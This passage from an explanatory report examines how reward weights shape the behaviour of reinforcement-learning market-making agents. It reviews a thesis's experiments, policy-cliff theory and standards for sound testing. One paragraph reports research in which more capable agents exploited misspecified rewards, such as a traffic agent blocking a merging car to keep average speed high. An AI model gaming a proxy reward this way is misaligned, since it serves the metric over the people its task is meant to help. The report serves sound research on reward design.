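Raising the factor from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered the result by 24 percentage points, while raising it from 2 to 100 changed almost nothing. The formula helps explain this, because the penalty's share of a gain rises with both the factor and the inventory. With a factor of 0.8, the agent always keeps at least a fifth of a gain. With a factor of 5, a gain lowers the reward whenever the inventory is above a fifth of the permitted limit, and with a factor of 100, whenever it is above 1%.

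The factor also affected customers. At high factors, the agent generally quoted wider spreads, traded less and more often paid other traders to take its stock.

The thesis also compares this formula with older ones. With a factor of 0.2, the new formula earned 28.1%, against 17.3% for asymmetric damping and 1.0% for a fixed penalty per share. But it earned less than asymmetric damping with a factor of 0.5, and much less with 0.8. The thesis tested the new formula at several weights but each older formula at only one, taken from earlier work, so the differences in earnings partly reflect the choice of weights. The evidence that the new formula reduces inventory is stronger, since it kept average holdings below 200 shares at all four factors compared, while the agent with asymmetric damping held 2,975 on average.

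### Eleven weights on profit

In another experiment, the weight on profit went from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the rest of the weight went to a penalty of 5 points per share held. Fernández Vicente tried this with the two networks and with one network trained on a single weighted reward. Some of the results were:

| Weight on profit | Penalty per share, relative to profit | Return, two networks | Return, one network |
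|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24.0% | 27.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 11.8% | 37.9% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 8.8% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 0 | No limit | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The relative penalty is 5(1 − w)/w, so equal steps in the weight w change it by very unequal amounts. Lowering w from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.69, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 25. Most of the fall in returns happened between 1 and 0.8, where the grid has only three points. A grid that doubled the relative penalty at each step would have been more informative.

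The top row gives a rough idea of the noise. At a weight of 1, both designs reward only profit, and so does the penalty design at a factor of zero. These three agents earned 24.0%, 27.6% and 24.5%.

The 37.9% is harder to explain, because an agent that maximised total profit perfectly could not earn more if its reward gave profit less weight. This agent owed almost 4,000 shares on average, so it may have been lucky with prices. It may also have been short-sighted, because the penalty-factor agents had a discount factor of 0.6 and these agents probably had the same. At that discount factor, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.6% of its value. An inventory penalty could then stand in for later losses that the agent ignored.

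Fernández Vicente trained five agents at each weight in the two-network design, then picked one at random and tested it five times. The reported variation therefore shows how much one agent's results differ between tests, not how much separately trained agents differ.

This also affects the comparison of designs. Of the 15 policies on the combined Pareto front, seven came from the two-network design, six from the single weighted reward and two from the penalty-factor formula. A front keeps only the best outcomes, so lucky runs improve it and unlucky ones are left out. The two-network design also leads the weighted reward on hypervolume, the area of outcomes that a set of policies matches or beats, but the thesis gives the scores as 9.62 to 8.46 in one place and 9.71 to 9.56 in another.

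### Why a small change can produce a jump

Suppose the market maker in the one-decision example can quote only 40 or 60 cents. Its score is hourly profit minus the weight times the half-spread:

| Weight | Score at 60 cents | Score at 40 cents | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.0 | 23.95 | 23.93 | 60 cents |
| 17.2 | 23.83 | 23.85 | 40 cents |

When the weight rises by about 1%, the best score falls by less than half a percent, so a designer who watched only the reward would see nothing unusual. But the half-spread falls by a third, the number of trades rises by 35% and profit falls by 10%.

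Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that this pattern is general. If no single reward changes by more than Δ, no action's long-run value changes by more than Δ/(1 − γ). Values therefore change smoothly, but the choice of action can still switch where two actions are tied. With γ at 0.99 and a change of 0.1 cents per step, values move by at most 10 cents, so the best action stays best if it leads the next best by more than 20 cents. A designer can estimate this lead before changing a weight. Away from ties, small changes may have no effect on the choice. In an example from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024), an agent goes right if a coefficient is positive and left if it is negative, whatever its size.

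Xu also proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, makes behaviour change smoothly as the weight changes. With a bonus of strength 1, the market maker above would quote 60 cents 50.5% of the time at a weight of 17.0, and 49.5% of the time at 17.2. The drawback is that customers pay different prices by chance.

Rivals can make results jump even if the agent's quotes change smoothly with the weights. Where investors always trade with the cheapest market maker, the agent loses all of those customers if a change in a weight moves its quote from just below a rival's to just above it. The agent's best quote also depends on how the rival behaves. If one rival's half-spread is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 6 cents, Ganesh and colleagues' formula gives a best half-spread of 3 cents for the agent. If the rival always quotes 5 cents, the agent's best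 half-spread is just under 5.

A rival that adapts can make the jump larger. Suppose the rival needs a spread of 3 cents to cover its costs, and a higher weight on narrow spreads moves the agent's spread from 3.1 to 2.9 cents. The rival leaves, and without competition the agent may do best with a much wider spread than before.

### Jumps without a change of weight

The same weights can also produce different behaviour in a more capable agent. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept nine flawed rewards fixed and varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their networks. The agents controlled traffic, pandemic rules, insulin doses and a video game. With five of the rewards, more capable agents did worse on the researchers' measure of the intended goal, and in four of those cases the decline was abrupt.

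One traffic simulation rewarded agents for average speed instead of travel time. Agents with small networks let a car merge onto the highway, but those with larger networks stopped it from merging, which kept the highway traffic fast and left the car stuck.

Only one of the four rewards with a wrong weight led to worse results, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or too small an area. This is a small sample from outside finance, but it suggests that a firm should retest its weights, and especially its measures, whenever it upgrades an agent.

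Xu tested a small change in reward more directly, using a language model trained with separate reward models for safety, human values and general tasks. Slightly changing only the safety reward model shifted scores across many tests of safety and values. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also made a large difference. However, Xu compared single trained models, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

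### Other causes of different results

Several results in the thesis show that outcomes can vary widely under the same reward. In an early experiment, three copies of one agent learned in the same market. One made an average profit of $129,000, and the others lost $5,000 and $45,000. A copy that trained without the other two made $159,000.

In a later experiment, Fernández Vicente kept the weight on profit at 0.9, trained agents against zero, one, five or seven learned rivals, and tested them in a market where the number of rivals kept changing. The agents trained against zero, one or five rivals had average wealth 14% above its starting level, compared with 7% for the agent trained against seven. When the agent trained without rivals kept learning during the test, its average wealth was 15% above the starting level with a learning rate of 0.05 and 9% above it with a rate of 0.1. These differences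 are as large as many of those between neighbouring weights.

Two rewards can share the same best policy and still train different agents. Cheridito and Weiss add the change in the market value of the agent's inventory to its cash flow at every step. These additions cancel out over a session, so they don't change which policy is best, but the agent learns much sooner whether a purchase was good. If one reward beats another in an experiment, the reason may be only that it is easier to learn from.

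### What a sound test requires

Researchers testing the weights should start with a range of values that includes zero, with more values where behaviour changes fastest. At each weight, they need to train many agents from different random seeds. Suppose the returns of agents that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With five agents at each of two weights, the average returns must differ by about 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Detecting a true gap of 2 points four times out of five would take more than 60 agents at each weight.

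The agents should then trade in conditions they have not seen, such as doubled volatility or more informed customers. New sessions from the same simulator are a weaker test. Rivals should be able to adapt to the agent at every weight, since a rival trained against one version may respond badly to another. Researchers should report what customers paid, how many orders went unfilled and how volatile prices were, alongside the firm's profit. Without these measures, a sweep of the weights can show only how much profit the firm loses by including a public-interest term.

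The market experiments in this section met these standards only in part:

| Experiment | Weights | Repeated training | Unseen conditions | Adaptive rivals | Public outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadighian, seven rewards | One setting per reward | No spread reported | A later month, partly used for tuning | No | No |
| Ganesh and colleagues, dealer market | One per penalty | Five seeds | Varied trends and rivals in training | Yes, rule-based | Quotes |
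| Fernández Vicente, penalty factors | Ten | Five runs | New sessions only | No | Quotes and trades |
| Fernández Vicente, profit weights | Eleven | Five trained, one tested | New sessions only | No | No |
| Fernández Vicente, changing rivals | One | Five runs | Changing number of rivals | Learned rivals | No |

Chan and Shelton's 2001 experiment did better on repetition and reported spreads as well as profit, but it had no rival market makers.
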